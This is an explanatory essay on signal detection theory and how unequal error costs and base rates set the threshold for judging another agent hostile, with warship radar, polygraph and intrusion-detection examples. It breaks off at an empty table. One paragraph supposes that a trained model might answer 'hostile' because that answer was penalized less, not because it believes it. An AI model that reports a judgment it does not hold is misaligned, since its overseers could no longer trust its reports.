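# Asymmetric error costs and the threshold for treating another agent as hostile

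## Two ways to be wrong about another agent

An agent that meets another agent often has to decide whether the other means it harm before it can be sure. It can mistakenly treat an attacker as harmless, or act against someone who meant no harm. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Missing an attack may be fatal, while a needless precaution may take only a few minutes, though in some settings the precaution is to kill the other agent. Statisticians, psychologists and biologists have studied how this difference should change the amount of evidence an agent needs before treating another as hostile, and whether people and animals judge accordingly. The same question now arises for AI systems, because their developers train them by penalising their errors.

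Most of this work rests on signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under unreliable evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists the kinds of questions the theory covers, such as whether a patient has cancer or whether an approaching plane intends to attack a ship.

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft that is approaching the ship and does not answer the radio. The aircraft is either hostile, meaning it will try to harm the ship, or benign, meaning it will not. The captain has to treat it as one or the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

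| | Captain treats it as hostile | Captain treats it as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft is hostile | Hit | Miss |
| Aircraft is benign | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A "hit" in this vocabulary is a correct judgment, not a missile striking its target. Doctors call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. Statisticians call them Type II and Type I errors, respectively.

### Evidence, sensitivity and the criterion

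The captain's evidence is the aircraft's speed, altitude, course and radio silence. Signal detection theory assumes that an observer combines such evidence into a single number, its strength. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, half sees an outline and perhaps smells a trace of perfume. Together these form a stronger or weaker impression that a person is coming. The impression varies from night to night even when the facts are the same, partly because the fog varies and partly because the nervous system does. Impressions of aircraft vary too, so the captain can mistake an airliner that has strayed off its route for an attacker, or an attacker for an airliner.

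Two overlapping bell curves describe the captain's situation. The horizontal axis shows the strength of the evidence, from "looks harmless" on the left to "looks like an attack" on the right, and the height of each curve shows how often each strength occurs. Benign aircraft produce the left curve, since most of them look harmless, and hostile aircraft produce the right one. Evidence that falls where the curves overlap could have come from either kind of aircraft.

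The sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely a curve spreads). It measures how well the evidence separates hostile aircraft from benign ones. The likelihood ratio at any point on the scale is the height of the hostile curve divided by the height of the benign curve. This is how many times more probable that evidence is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is benign. The ratio equals 1 where the curves cross and rises to the right.

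The captain needs a cut-off on this scale, called the criterion or threshold, and the ship treats an aircraft as hostile when the evidence exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of the hostile curve to the right of the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the benign curve to the right of it. Because the same criterion applies to both curves, the two rates rise and fall together, so a captain who lowers the criterion to catch more attackers will also treat more airliners as hostile.

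Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through a face recognition example whose numbers apply equally to aircraft. He takes a sensitivity of 2 and compares a criterion midway between the peaks of the bell curves with one a standard deviation lower. The first two rows below show those cases, and the other rows follow from the same curves.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Misses per 100 hostile aircraft | False alarms per 100 benign aircraft |
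|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Midway between the peaks | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | One standard deviation lower | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | One standard deviation higher | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | Midway between the peaks | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | Low enough to miss only 2 | 2 | 16 |

With sensitivity fixed at 2, the captain can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Better evidence can reduce both. To miss only two attackers in a hundred, the captain must wrongly treat 50 benign aircraft in a hundred as hostile at a sensitivity of 2, but only 16 at a sensitivity of 3. A second sensor, a few more minutes of watching, or a reply on the radio might bring such an improvement. This reasoning assumes, as Swets and colleagues also do, that the captain always gives the same answer to the same evidence. A captain who wavers will make more errors with the same radar.

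Better evidence rarely eliminates the overlap between hostile and harmless agents. CREATE (2022), a homeland security research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this point about algorithms that score airline passengers for extra screening or a no-fly list. It argues that however accurate the algorithm is, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap, so somebody still has to choose a threshold.

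The response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint. A captain who uses the midpoint has a c of 0, and one whose criterion lies a standard deviation lower has a c of −1, so negative values mean a greater readiness to say "hostile". Psychologists report c and d′ separately because accuracy depends on both. If half of the aircraft are hostile, the captain in the first row is right 84% of the time and the captain in the second row 74% of the time. An admiral who looked only at those scores would conclude that the second captain is worse at telling aircraft apart, although both are equally good at it. Testing with only one sort of aircraft would mislead the admiral even more, since a lookout who reports every contact as hostile would get a perfect score if all of them were. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, write that thousands of applications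 have confirmed that changing the costs and rewards of the answers mainly affects the criterion, while changing the strength of the signal mainly affects sensitivity.

Where to set the criterion depends on two things the curves don't show, the harm each error does and the base rate (p), which is the share of encountered agents that are hostile. Landy observes that on a road where hardly anybody walks, one should want stronger evidence before concluding that someone is there. The two considerations can conflict. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, a false alarm means an annoyed passenger and a miss may mean a hijacking. That difference in harm is a reason to set a low criterion, but almost no suitcase contains a weapon, which is a reason to set a high one. An exact formula combines the two considerations.

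The hit rate is the share of hostile aircraft that the captain treats as hostile. It is easy to confuse with the positive predictive value, which is the share of aircraft treated as hostile that really are hostile. When the base rate of hostile aircraft is low, the positive predictive value can be very low even if the hit rate is high.

### From radar to smoke detectors

Part of this theory dates from 1860, when the German physicist Gustav Fechner proposed that a sensation varies from one occasion to the next because of noise in the nervous system. Wixted explains that, on this view, someone who judges the lighter of two weights to be heavier is reporting what they felt rather than guessing. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson distinguished the two types of error in hypothesis testing. The words "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" seem to come from the Second World War, and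 Ashby and Wenger trace them to problems such as whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine.

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Michigan combined these ideas in 1953 and 1954. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, derived the best possible receiver for deciding whether a varying voltage is noise alone or a signal mixed with noise, for several cases. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. Yost, Patterson and Feth (2021), in *David M. Green and Psychoacoustics*, illustrate the theory with a radar operator who must decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is a plane. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied the analysis to people looking for a faint light against a uniform background. David Green and John Swets collected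 the work in their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which later authors on error costs routinely cite.

Detecting an aircraft is easier than judging what its pilot intends. A hostile pilot, unlike static on a screen, can choose to look harmless. The basic theory takes the curves as given, but here they shift with the pilot's choices.

Biologists have used the argument about error costs to explain why bodies and minds seem to overreact so often. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares anxiety, pain, vomiting and cough to a household smoke alarm. People put up with an alarm that goes off when they burn the toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire. In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that a lion may have made. Fleeing uses 100 calories, being caught is equivalent to losing 10,000, and fleeing gives complete protection. The animal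 should therefore flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of its flights will be false alarms and that these are nonetheless normal. The figure is right for noises that carry exactly a 1% chance of a lion. The animal will also flee from noises that carry a higher chance, so the share of false alarms among all its flights should be lower, though it may still be large.

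The principle is a special case of signal detection theory. Nesse says it applies when responding takes few resources, failing to respond to real danger is very harmful, and the danger is uncertain. In his table of outcomes, a false alarm wastes only the energy of the response, and the animal that responds bears that loss. Sending a ship's crew to their stations fits that description fairly well, but firing a missile at an aircraft does not, because if the aircraft turns out to be an airliner, the greatest harm falls on the people aboard.

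Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, applied similar reasoning to people's beliefs about one another. According to the theory, where one of two errors was regularly more harmful over evolutionary history, natural selection favoured judgments biased towards the less harmful one, even if the bias made errors more frequent overall. They tested the theory on courtship, arguing that in ancestral conditions a woman who overestimated a man's commitment stood to lose more than one who underestimated it. They therefore predicted that women would underestimate it. In their first study, of 217 undergraduates, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and men rated it at 3.96. That gap fits the prediction but doesn't by itself show that the women were wrong. Haselton and Buss acknowledge that intentions can't be measured directly, so they had to judge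 accuracy by comparing different people's reports.

Others had already applied the reasoning about courtship to enemies. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) collects studies from many fields that had arrived at the same logic, several of them independently. One is a 1998 argument by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock that a state makes a better error by overestimating its rivals' aggression, and arming in response, than by assuming goodwill and risking exploitation or attack. Johnson and colleagues classify it as a narrative argument, without a mathematical model or an experiment behind it. It also leaves open how the rival responds to the new weapons.

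### Believing, acting and saying

A careful account has to distinguish between believing that another agent is hostile, acting as if it were, and saying that it is. Writers on this subject often conflate the three.

A belief here is a probability. It is calibrated if it matches frequency, so that 10% of the agents a judge gives a 10% chance of being hostile are in fact hostile. Swets and colleagues stress that such an estimate is not yet a decision. In their example from breast screening, a 5% probability of cancer may be enough to send a woman for further examination. The radiologist who sends her thinks she is very likely healthy, and is not making a mistake by sending her. Swets and colleagues add that a decision-maker with several possible actions can set several thresholds on the same probability. The captain might radio a warning at 2%, call the crew to stations at 10%, and hold fire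 until the probability was far higher.

One can therefore act as if an agent were hostile without believing that it is. Johnson and colleagues make the same distinction for crossing a road. A pedestrian may always look for cars because they have weighed how bad being hit would be, or because they tend to overestimate how often cars come. An observer could not tell which from the behaviour alone. Nesse's principle concerns responses such as flight, whereas Haselton and Buss write about inferences. Researchers still disagree about whether selection has distorted belief itself or only lowered the threshold for action.

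Calling an agent hostile is also an action, with its own rewards and penalties. A lookout whose officers punish missed attacks and overlook false reports has reason to shout "hostile" on weak evidence, even while thinking that the contact is probably an airliner. Experimental psychologists have worried for decades about this gap between what people report and what they believe. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards describe it as a problem for every researcher on perception, who must find reasons to believe that a subject's answers faithfully report what went on in the subject's head. Green (2020), in *A homily on signal detection theory*, reminded his colleagues that sensations are private and that the observer's response on a given trial is the only objective fact. The measured bias c is calculated from responses, so an experimenter who finds a c of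 −1 cannot tell from that number alone whether the subject overestimates the danger or estimates it correctly and says "hostile" to be safe.

For some purposes, the distinction can safely be ignored. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a 2023 model of animals that listen to other species' alarm calls, treats the caller's flight and its call as one decision, on the assumption that they happen at the same moment. This simplification would fail for an animal that gained by calling without fleeing. It also fails for people, who can give a warning they do not believe or prepare for a danger without warning anyone.

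Haselton and Buss applied their argument to machines from the start. They wrote that engineers should bias a device towards its less harmful error, as they do with fire alarms. Engineers choose a fire alarm's bias deliberately, but training a machine-learning model might produce a bias that nobody chose. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters to lower the loss, a numerical score of its errors. If the loss increases by ten points for a missed attacker and one for a false alarm, adjustments that make the model treat more agents as hostile will often lower it. Such training might do to a model what, according to error management theory, selection did to human judgment. Developers can look up the penalties if they wrote them down as numbers, whereas biologists have to reconstruct how harmful each error was to our ancestors. The finished model might then overestimate hostility.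 It might equally estimate hostility correctly and act on a low probability, or answer "hostile" simply because that answer was penalized less in training.

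## Setting the threshold from base rates and costs

The best criterion, on the usual account, is the one that minimises expected cost, which is the average harm from errors over many similar encounters. Suppose the captain has looked at the evidence and puts the probability that an aircraft is hostile at q. Treating the aircraft as benign is an error only if it is hostile, so the expected cost of doing so is q × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Treating it as hostile is an error only if it is benign, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. The captain should treat the aircraft as hostile when

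(1 − q) × C_FA < q × C_miss,

which rearranges to

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or slightly under 1%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects q to the evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, so that a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

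q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × likelihood ratio.

Combining this with the threshold on q gives a threshold on the evidence. The captain should treat the aircraft as hostile when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × C_FA/C_miss.

The right-hand side is the required likelihood ratio, β*. It rises as hostile aircraft become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. Landy reaches the same rule by maximising expected gain instead of minimising expected cost.

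The cost of each error is the harm it leads to minus the harm the correct decision would have led to. Suppose a hostile aircraft does 120 units of harm to an unprepared ship and 20 units to a ship whose crew is at stations. The cost of a miss is 100, because the ship would have suffered 20 units of harm even if the crew had been ready. The same subtraction gives the 1% threshold in Nesse's example of the animal that may have heard a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, and staying when there is one costs 10,000. A miss therefore costs 10,000 − 100 = 9,900, and the threshold is 100/(100 + 9,900), which is exactly 1%. If fleeing saved the animal only half the time, a miss would cost 4,900 and the threshold would rise to 2%.

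When the two bell curves have the same width, the rule also gives a position for the criterion. Let x be the strength of the evidence in standard deviations above the benign peak, so that the hostile peak lies at d′. The likelihood ratio at x is then exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β* and solving for x gives

x* = d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the peaks, and ln(β*)/d′ is the best response bias, c. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the base rate and the costs each shift the criterion by a separate amount, and the two shifts add up.

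### A worked example

Suppose a ship's captain must decide whether to call the crew to stations when an unidentified aircraft approaches. The captain's sensitivity is 2, and 1% of such aircraft are hostile. The cost of a needless call is 1 unit, and the cost of a miss is 100. The rarity of hostile aircraft gives a factor of 99 and the costs give a factor of 1/100, so β* is 0.99 and the criterion is almost exactly at the midpoint, 1.0. The criterion would be 3.3 if it were set from rarity alone and −1.3 if it were set from the costs alone.

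| Policy | Hostile aircraft missed | False alarms among benign aircraft | Expected cost per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call the crew | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Always call the crew | 0% | 100% | 0.99 |
| Make the fewest errors (d′ = 2, criterion 3.3) | 90% | 0.05% | 0.90 |
| Minimise expected cost (d′ = 2, criterion 1.0) | 16% | 16% | 0.32 |
| Minimise expected cost (d′ = 3, criterion 1.5) | 7% | 7% | 0.13 |

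The captain who makes the fewest errors is right about 99% of aircraft but misses nine attackers in ten. The captain who minimises expected loss is right about only 84% of aircraft, but has about a third of the expected loss. On average, about 19 in 20 of the aircraft for which this second captain calls the crew to stations will be benign. Even when the evidence takes its most likely value for a hostile aircraft, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is only 7%, though that is well above the threshold for calling the crew.

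The captain needs only a rough estimate of the ratio between the costs, because moderate errors in it do little harm. A captain who thinks a miss costs 200 when it costs 100 will lose 0.34 per aircraft instead of 0.32. One who overestimates the cost of a miss tenfold will lose 0.57, mostly through needless calls. By contrast, raising the sensitivity from 2 to 3 saves 0.18 per aircraft.

### Why poor evidence calls for more bias

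The best response bias is ln(β*)/d′, so the same costs and base rate require a larger bias when the evidence is weaker. This effect is hard to see in the example because ln(β*) is nearly zero, but it becomes obvious if a miss costs 1,000 and everything else stays the same.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Best response bias (c) | Misses per 100 hostile aircraft | False alarms per 100 benign aircraft | Cost per aircraft at the best criterion | Cost per aircraft at the midpoint |
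|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.3 | 0.2 | 97 | 0.98 | 3.39 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 1.6 | 56 | 0.71 | 1.74 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 23 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

At a sensitivity of 1, the captain should call the crew for almost every aircraft, and using the radar hardly reduces losses compared with always calling. Keeping the criterion at the midpoint would add 2.4 units of loss per aircraft, compared with 0.4 at a sensitivity of 3.

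Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, compare this to crossing a cluttered room barefoot. People walk more slowly in dim light, even though the floor holds no more objects and stepping on one hurts no more than before. Lynn and Barrett infer that researchers can mistake a strong bias for a separate impairment. If someone distinguishes angry faces from calm ones poorly and also sees anger readily, the bias may be a sensible adjustment to the poor sensitivity. Someone with equally poor sensitivity but an ordinary bias may have two problems, the poor sensitivity and a failure to adjust for it.

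### When the base rate is unknown

A captain in unfamiliar waters may have no idea what share of aircraft is hostile. The minimax rule handles this by choosing the criterion whose worst possible expected cost is lowest. For any fixed criterion, the expected cost changes in a straight line as p goes from 0 to 1, so the worst case is either that every aircraft is benign or that every aircraft is hostile. Lowering the criterion makes the all-benign case more costly and the all-hostile case less so. The best compromise is where the two are equal:

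C_miss × miss rate = C_FA × false-alarm rate.

With costs of 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and a sensitivity of 2, this puts the criterion at −0.47. The captain then misses 0.7% of hostile aircraft, calls the crew for 68% of benign ones, and loses an average of 0.68 per aircraft whatever the base rate is. A captain who knew that 16% of aircraft were hostile would choose the same criterion. If only 1% are hostile, the average loss of 0.68 is more than double the 0.32 that the best criterion for that base rate would give. If 10% are hostile, a captain who had assumed 1% would lose an average of 1.7 per aircraft instead of 0.68.

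Decision-makers usually know something about the base rate, and even partial knowledge helps. A captain who is sure that no more than 5% of aircraft are hostile can apply the minimax rule to that range alone. With these costs, the worst case in that range is 5%, so the captain should use the criterion for 5%, which is 0.17.

The Neyman-Pearson rule requires neither a base rate nor costs. The captain sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and catches as many hostile aircraft as possible within it. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best way to do this is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio. With a limit of 5% and a sensitivity of 2, the criterion is 1.64 and the captain catches 64% of hostile aircraft.

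Limiting the false-alarm rate suits a captain whose crew can stand only so many interruptions, but choosing the limit implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, a 5% limit minimises expected harm only if a miss is about 27 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is really 100 times as harmful, the 5% limit leads to an expected harm of 0.41 per aircraft, counting a false alarm as 1, while the best limit would reduce it to 0.32.

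### Responses between ignoring and attacking

If the captain can also fire, the best of the three responses is the one with the lowest expected cost at the current value of q.

Suppose firing on a hostile aircraft in time prevents all harm, while firing on a benign one causes 500 units of harm. The figures for the other two responses are unchanged.

| Response | Cost if the aircraft is hostile | Cost if it is benign | Best when the probability of hostility is |
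|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 120 | 0 | below 1% |
| Call the crew to stations | 20 | 1 | between 1% and 96% |
| Fire | 0 | 500 | above 96% |

If the captain could only ignore the aircraft or fire, firing would be the better choice once the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeded 81%. The option of calling the crew raises that threshold to 96%, because firing then has to be better than holding fire with the crew ready. A precaution with little downside therefore lowers the probability at which the captain should respond and raises the probability at which the captain should attack. At a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 2, about 0.2% of hostile aircraft would look hostile enough to justify firing, compared with about 83% at a sensitivity of 5.

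The 500 units must include the harm to the people on a benign aircraft, because a captain who counted only the ship's losses would fire much sooner. The captain could also watch for longer, and the value of doing so depends on what the captain might learn and how much time remains.

### The dispute over repeated encounters

The calculations so far treat each encounter as a separate decision with fixed costs. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, argue that this assumption has misled biologists. They found that in many situations an animal should flee less readily where predators are more common, the opposite of what the standard formula implies.

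In their main model, an animal uses one unit of energy in each period and finds two units if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves run out, and it reproduces on reaching ten units. The best threshold for fleeing rose as the chance of a predator in each period increased from 5% to 20%. An animal that flees loses energy and has to forage again later, when predators will be just as common. It can flee from every rustle and still find enough food if predators are rare, but it would starve if it did so where they are common.

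*Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions* (McNamara and Trimmer, 2019) uses a simpler model to show how this affects the formula. Let θ be the probability that the animal eventually gains one more unit of energy, and suppose it needs one more to reach its goal. If it forages safely, it succeeds. If it flees, it ends up two units short and succeeds with probability θ². If a predator catches it, it fails. A false alarm therefore costs 1 − θ² and a miss costs θ².

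With a sensitivity of 2 and no other causes of death, raising the chance of a predator from 10% to 20% lowers θ from about 0.98 to 0.93. The rarity factor, (1 − p)/p, falls from 9 to 4, which on its own would make the animal more wary. But the cost ratio triples, from about 0.05 to 0.15, because a missed meal is now harder to make up and the future the animal would lose to a predator is worth less. The required likelihood ratio therefore rises from about 0.46 to 0.62, so the animal should be bolder.

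McNamara and Trimmer call the formula "perfectly sound" for a single decision with fixed payoffs. The mistake is to change the base rate without updating the payoffs. The reversal disappears if fleeing doesn't use up reserves, or if the danger is likely to pass soon, since waiting is then worthwhile. Trimmer and colleagues found that when animals also die from causes they can't control, increasing danger should first make them more wary and then bolder.

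Holen and Sherratt (2021), in *Coping with Danger and Deception*, replied that biologists already had models of repeated encounters, including models of choosing prey, searching for mates and helping relatives. They show that these are variants of a second standard model, in which more danger can make an animal either more or less willing to accept what it meets. Danger can make the animal more willing only if the bad outcome is bad relative to the alternatives, rather than harmful in itself. For example, a predator does better to eat prey that yields little food when good prey is scarce, but poisonous prey harms it whatever else is available.

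The reversal in Trimmer and colleagues' result may arise because an animal that dies loses only its remaining prospects, which shrink as predators multiply. An attack that does a fixed amount of damage is different, and so is a precaution that leaves the judge no worse placed for the next encounter. Calling a crew to stations is usually such a precaution, so the standard formula should work well for the captain. It would work less well if the ship had to turn back at every alarm and cross the same waters again.

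Repeated encounters raise a further difficulty when the judge has to learn the base rate and the appearance of hostile agents from experience. Sherratt and O'Neill (2023), in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, asked 36 volunteers to accept or reject 50 grey circles each. Good and bad circles tended to differ in shade. Accepting a good circle earned a point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting a circle earned nothing and did not reveal whether it was good. In all four versions of the task, the volunteers earned less on average than they would have if they had known the best threshold from the start.

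A judge who avoids every suspicious stranger never finds out how many were harmless, so an excessive fear can last indefinitely. Accepting some doubtful strangers would correct it, but this is dangerous when a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. A judge who eventually learns what each stranger was, including those it avoided, can correct its fear without taking that risk.

### Whether people move their criterion far enough

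In laboratory experiments, people usually move their criterion in the right direction when base rates or rewards change, but not as far as the formula requires. Psychologists call this conservatism, and it can make a person either too ready or too reluctant to see hostility. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports it in all five of its conditions, each with about 200 people.

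Even large penalties may not stop people from making the more costly error. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants took a memory test in which one kind of error had especially serious consequences and their memories gave them almost no useful evidence. They could have avoided the serious error by always giving the safe answer, but they made it on average at least 25% of the time, even with feedback on every trial. Another experiment, which used a financial penalty, produced similar results. The experimenters conclude that most people will use even poor information before they rely on a simple rule about which error to avoid.

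This suggests that people adjust least adequately where bias matters most, and *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports a similar pattern. As image contrast decreased, participants' criteria fell further short of the optimum for the base rate. This is partly a mathematical effect, since the optimal bias grows without limit as sensitivity approaches zero, and no real person could match it. People do adjust somewhat. In an experiment on recognising facial emotions, Lynn and Barrett found that participants who discriminated poorly tended to have stronger biases, as they should. Participants whose bias was closer to the optimum for their own sensitivity also earned more points.

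People seem to adapt more easily to base rates than to payoffs. Lynn and Barrett point out that this could bias them in the wrong direction when targets are rare, which calls for a high criterion, but misses are harmful, which calls for a low one. The captain in the worked example faces this conflict. Suppose the captain allows fully for the rarity of hostile aircraft but moves the criterion only half as far as the costs require. The criterion will then be 2.1 instead of the optimal 1.0. The captain will miss 56% of attackers, and the average loss per aircraft will be 0.57 instead of 0.32.

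In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, observers searched medical images for a type of immature blood cell that can indicate leukaemia. When they received feedback on their answers, they became less willing to report the cells when the cells were rare. That shift would reduce the number of errors, but it is dangerous if missing the disease is much worse than ordering another test.

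Researchers disagree about why people adjust too little. *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* (2019) found that people's criteria were best predicted by assuming they distort the probabilities and the value of the rewards before combining them. Landy mentions another possibility, that people choose their criteria optimally and psychologists have assumed the wrong shape for the evidence curves. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* had people either choose between two answers or set the criterion directly, with the same underlying probabilities, and they fell further short when choosing between answers. Distorted probabilities or a wrong assumption about the curves should have affected both tasks equally, so neither can fully explain the result. The paper suggests that people were partly matching probabilities,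 which means giving each answer about as often as it is likely to be correct. Someone who did this when facing a 10% chance of attack would take precautions about one time in ten, but if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, they should take them every time.

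## Screening many agents when few are hostile

The captain who minimises expected cost will call the crew to stations for many harmless aircraft. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 unidentified aircraft that approach over the years are hostile. With a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion almost exactly at the midpoint, the captain calls the crew for 84 of the hostile aircraft and misses 16. The captain also calls the crew for about 16% of the 9,900 benign aircraft, or about 1,580. Only 84 of the roughly 1,660 calls are for hostile aircraft, so the positive predictive value is 5%.

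If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate,

positive predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

The top of the fraction is the share of all agents that are both hostile and flagged, and the bottom is the share that are flagged at all. In odds, this is Bayes' rule again:

odds that a flagged agent is hostile = p / (1 − p) × H/F.

For the captain, H/F is about 5.3 and the odds of hostility before a flag are 1 to 99, so the odds after a flag are about 1 to 19.

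The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a result by the accuracy of the test while neglecting how rare the condition is. An example is concluding that a flagged aircraft is 84% likely to be hostile because the radar correctly classifies 84% of hostile aircraft and 84% of benign ones.

The captain can avoid the fallacy and still call the crew for every flagged aircraft. Calling them is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 1%, and for flagged aircraft that chance averages 5%. Over the 10,000 aircraft, the needless calls cause 1,580 units of harm and the 84 correct ones prevent 8,400.

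The 5% is an average. An aircraft that barely exceeds the criterion has about a 1% chance of being hostile, and one with much stronger evidence against it has a far higher chance. An officer who hears only an alarm bell can't tell these aircraft apart the way a captain who sees the radar picture can.

A severe response, by contrast, would do far more harm than it prevented. If the captain fired on every flagged aircraft, he would prevent about 10,000 units of harm, but the 1,580 mistakes, at 500 units each, would cause about 790,000.

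### Why rarity matters more than accuracy

The next table gives the positive predictive value at different base rates, with the criterion always at the midpoint.

| Sensitivity (d′) | 50% hostile | 10% hostile | 1% hostile | 0.1% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 84% | 37% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 93% | 61% | 12% | 1.4% |

At a base rate of 10%, halving the sensitivity from 2 to 1 lowers the positive predictive value from 37% to 20%. If the sensitivity stays at 2 but hostile aircraft are ten times rarer, the positive predictive value falls to 5%. When the base rate is low, the positive predictive value is almost proportional to it. Base rates can differ by factors of thousands, while H/F rises only from about 2 to 14 between the top and bottom rows of the table.

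Few real tests do better than the bottom row. Scurich, John and Burns report in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* that common diagnostic tests usually have a sensitivity between 1 and 2 and rarely reach 3. They list 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces and 1.5 to 2.7 for polygraphs, depending on the source. They calculate that reducing both error rates to 1% requires a sensitivity above 4.5. Even with error rates that low, half of the alarms would be false if 1% of agents were hostile.

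A stricter criterion also raises the share of flags that are correct. At a base rate of 1%, with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 3, the captain would be right in 54% of flags but would miss 84% of attackers.

If the base rate falls far enough, even a minor precaution stops being worthwhile at the old criterion. Suppose only 0.1% of aircraft are hostile and the captain still uses the midpoint. The average flagged aircraft now has a 0.5% chance of being hostile, which is below the 1% needed to justify calling the crew. Acting on every flag produces an average loss of 0.17 units per aircraft, compared with 0.10 if the captain never calls the crew. The captain should raise the criterion to about 2.15, which reduces the average loss to 0.07.

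### Spies and computer intruders

The US Department of Energy has used polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses, to screen laboratory employees for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) analyzes screening in a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. The council assumes a test with a sensitivity equivalent to about 1.8, which it considers better than real polygraph screening could achieve.

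| How the examiners set the threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| To cause few false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal would be correct for 99.9%. Passing at that threshold is also weak evidence of loyalty, since about 0.08% of those who pass are spies, compared with 0.1% of the whole workforce. The Council nevertheless found that many security officials regarded anyone who passed as cleared, and it warned that this could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

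The same polygraph can be much more informative in a criminal investigation. In another of the Council's examples, a weaker test catches half the people who are lying. If half the suspects are guilty, a suspect who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty. If 1 in 1,000 employees is a spy, an employee who fails the same test has a 0.4% chance of being one.

The Council concluded that if agencies use polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. It cited the CIA, where several hundred unresolved polygraph cases had once left officers effectively suspended, some for years. It accepted that a threshold that flags more people makes sense where false alarms do less harm, as they may when an agency is screening applicants it can easily replace. It thought that polygraphs probably deter some spies and prompt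 some confessions, but it found little research on what makes them a deterrent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), Congress directed the department to revamp its polygraph programme in light of these findings.

Computer security has even lower base rates. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small computer installation that records 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. If its detection software catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. At one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real.

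Axelsson then compared these figures with published tests of detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real. A few came close to the rate he wanted. Most of these worked from known attacks or from examples of normal behaviour, and in the largest evaluation detection rates fell sharply for new attacks.

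Both calculations rest on assumed base rates. Axelsson described his as subjective. The Council wrote that nobody knows the true base rate in a screening programme, and could say only that major security threats almost certainly made up far less than 1% of employees. If the true share is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the positive predictive value is also uncertain by a factor of about ten.

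### Testing flagged agents again

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a lookout with a telescope examines every aircraft the radar flags, with the same sensitivity and criterion as the radar, and the captain keeps only those the lookout also flags. The benefit depends on whether the two tests are independent, meaning that a benign aircraft that fooled the radar is no more likely than any other benign aircraft to fool the lookout, and the same holds for hostile aircraft.

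| Tests | Hostile aircraft flagged | Benign aircraft flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
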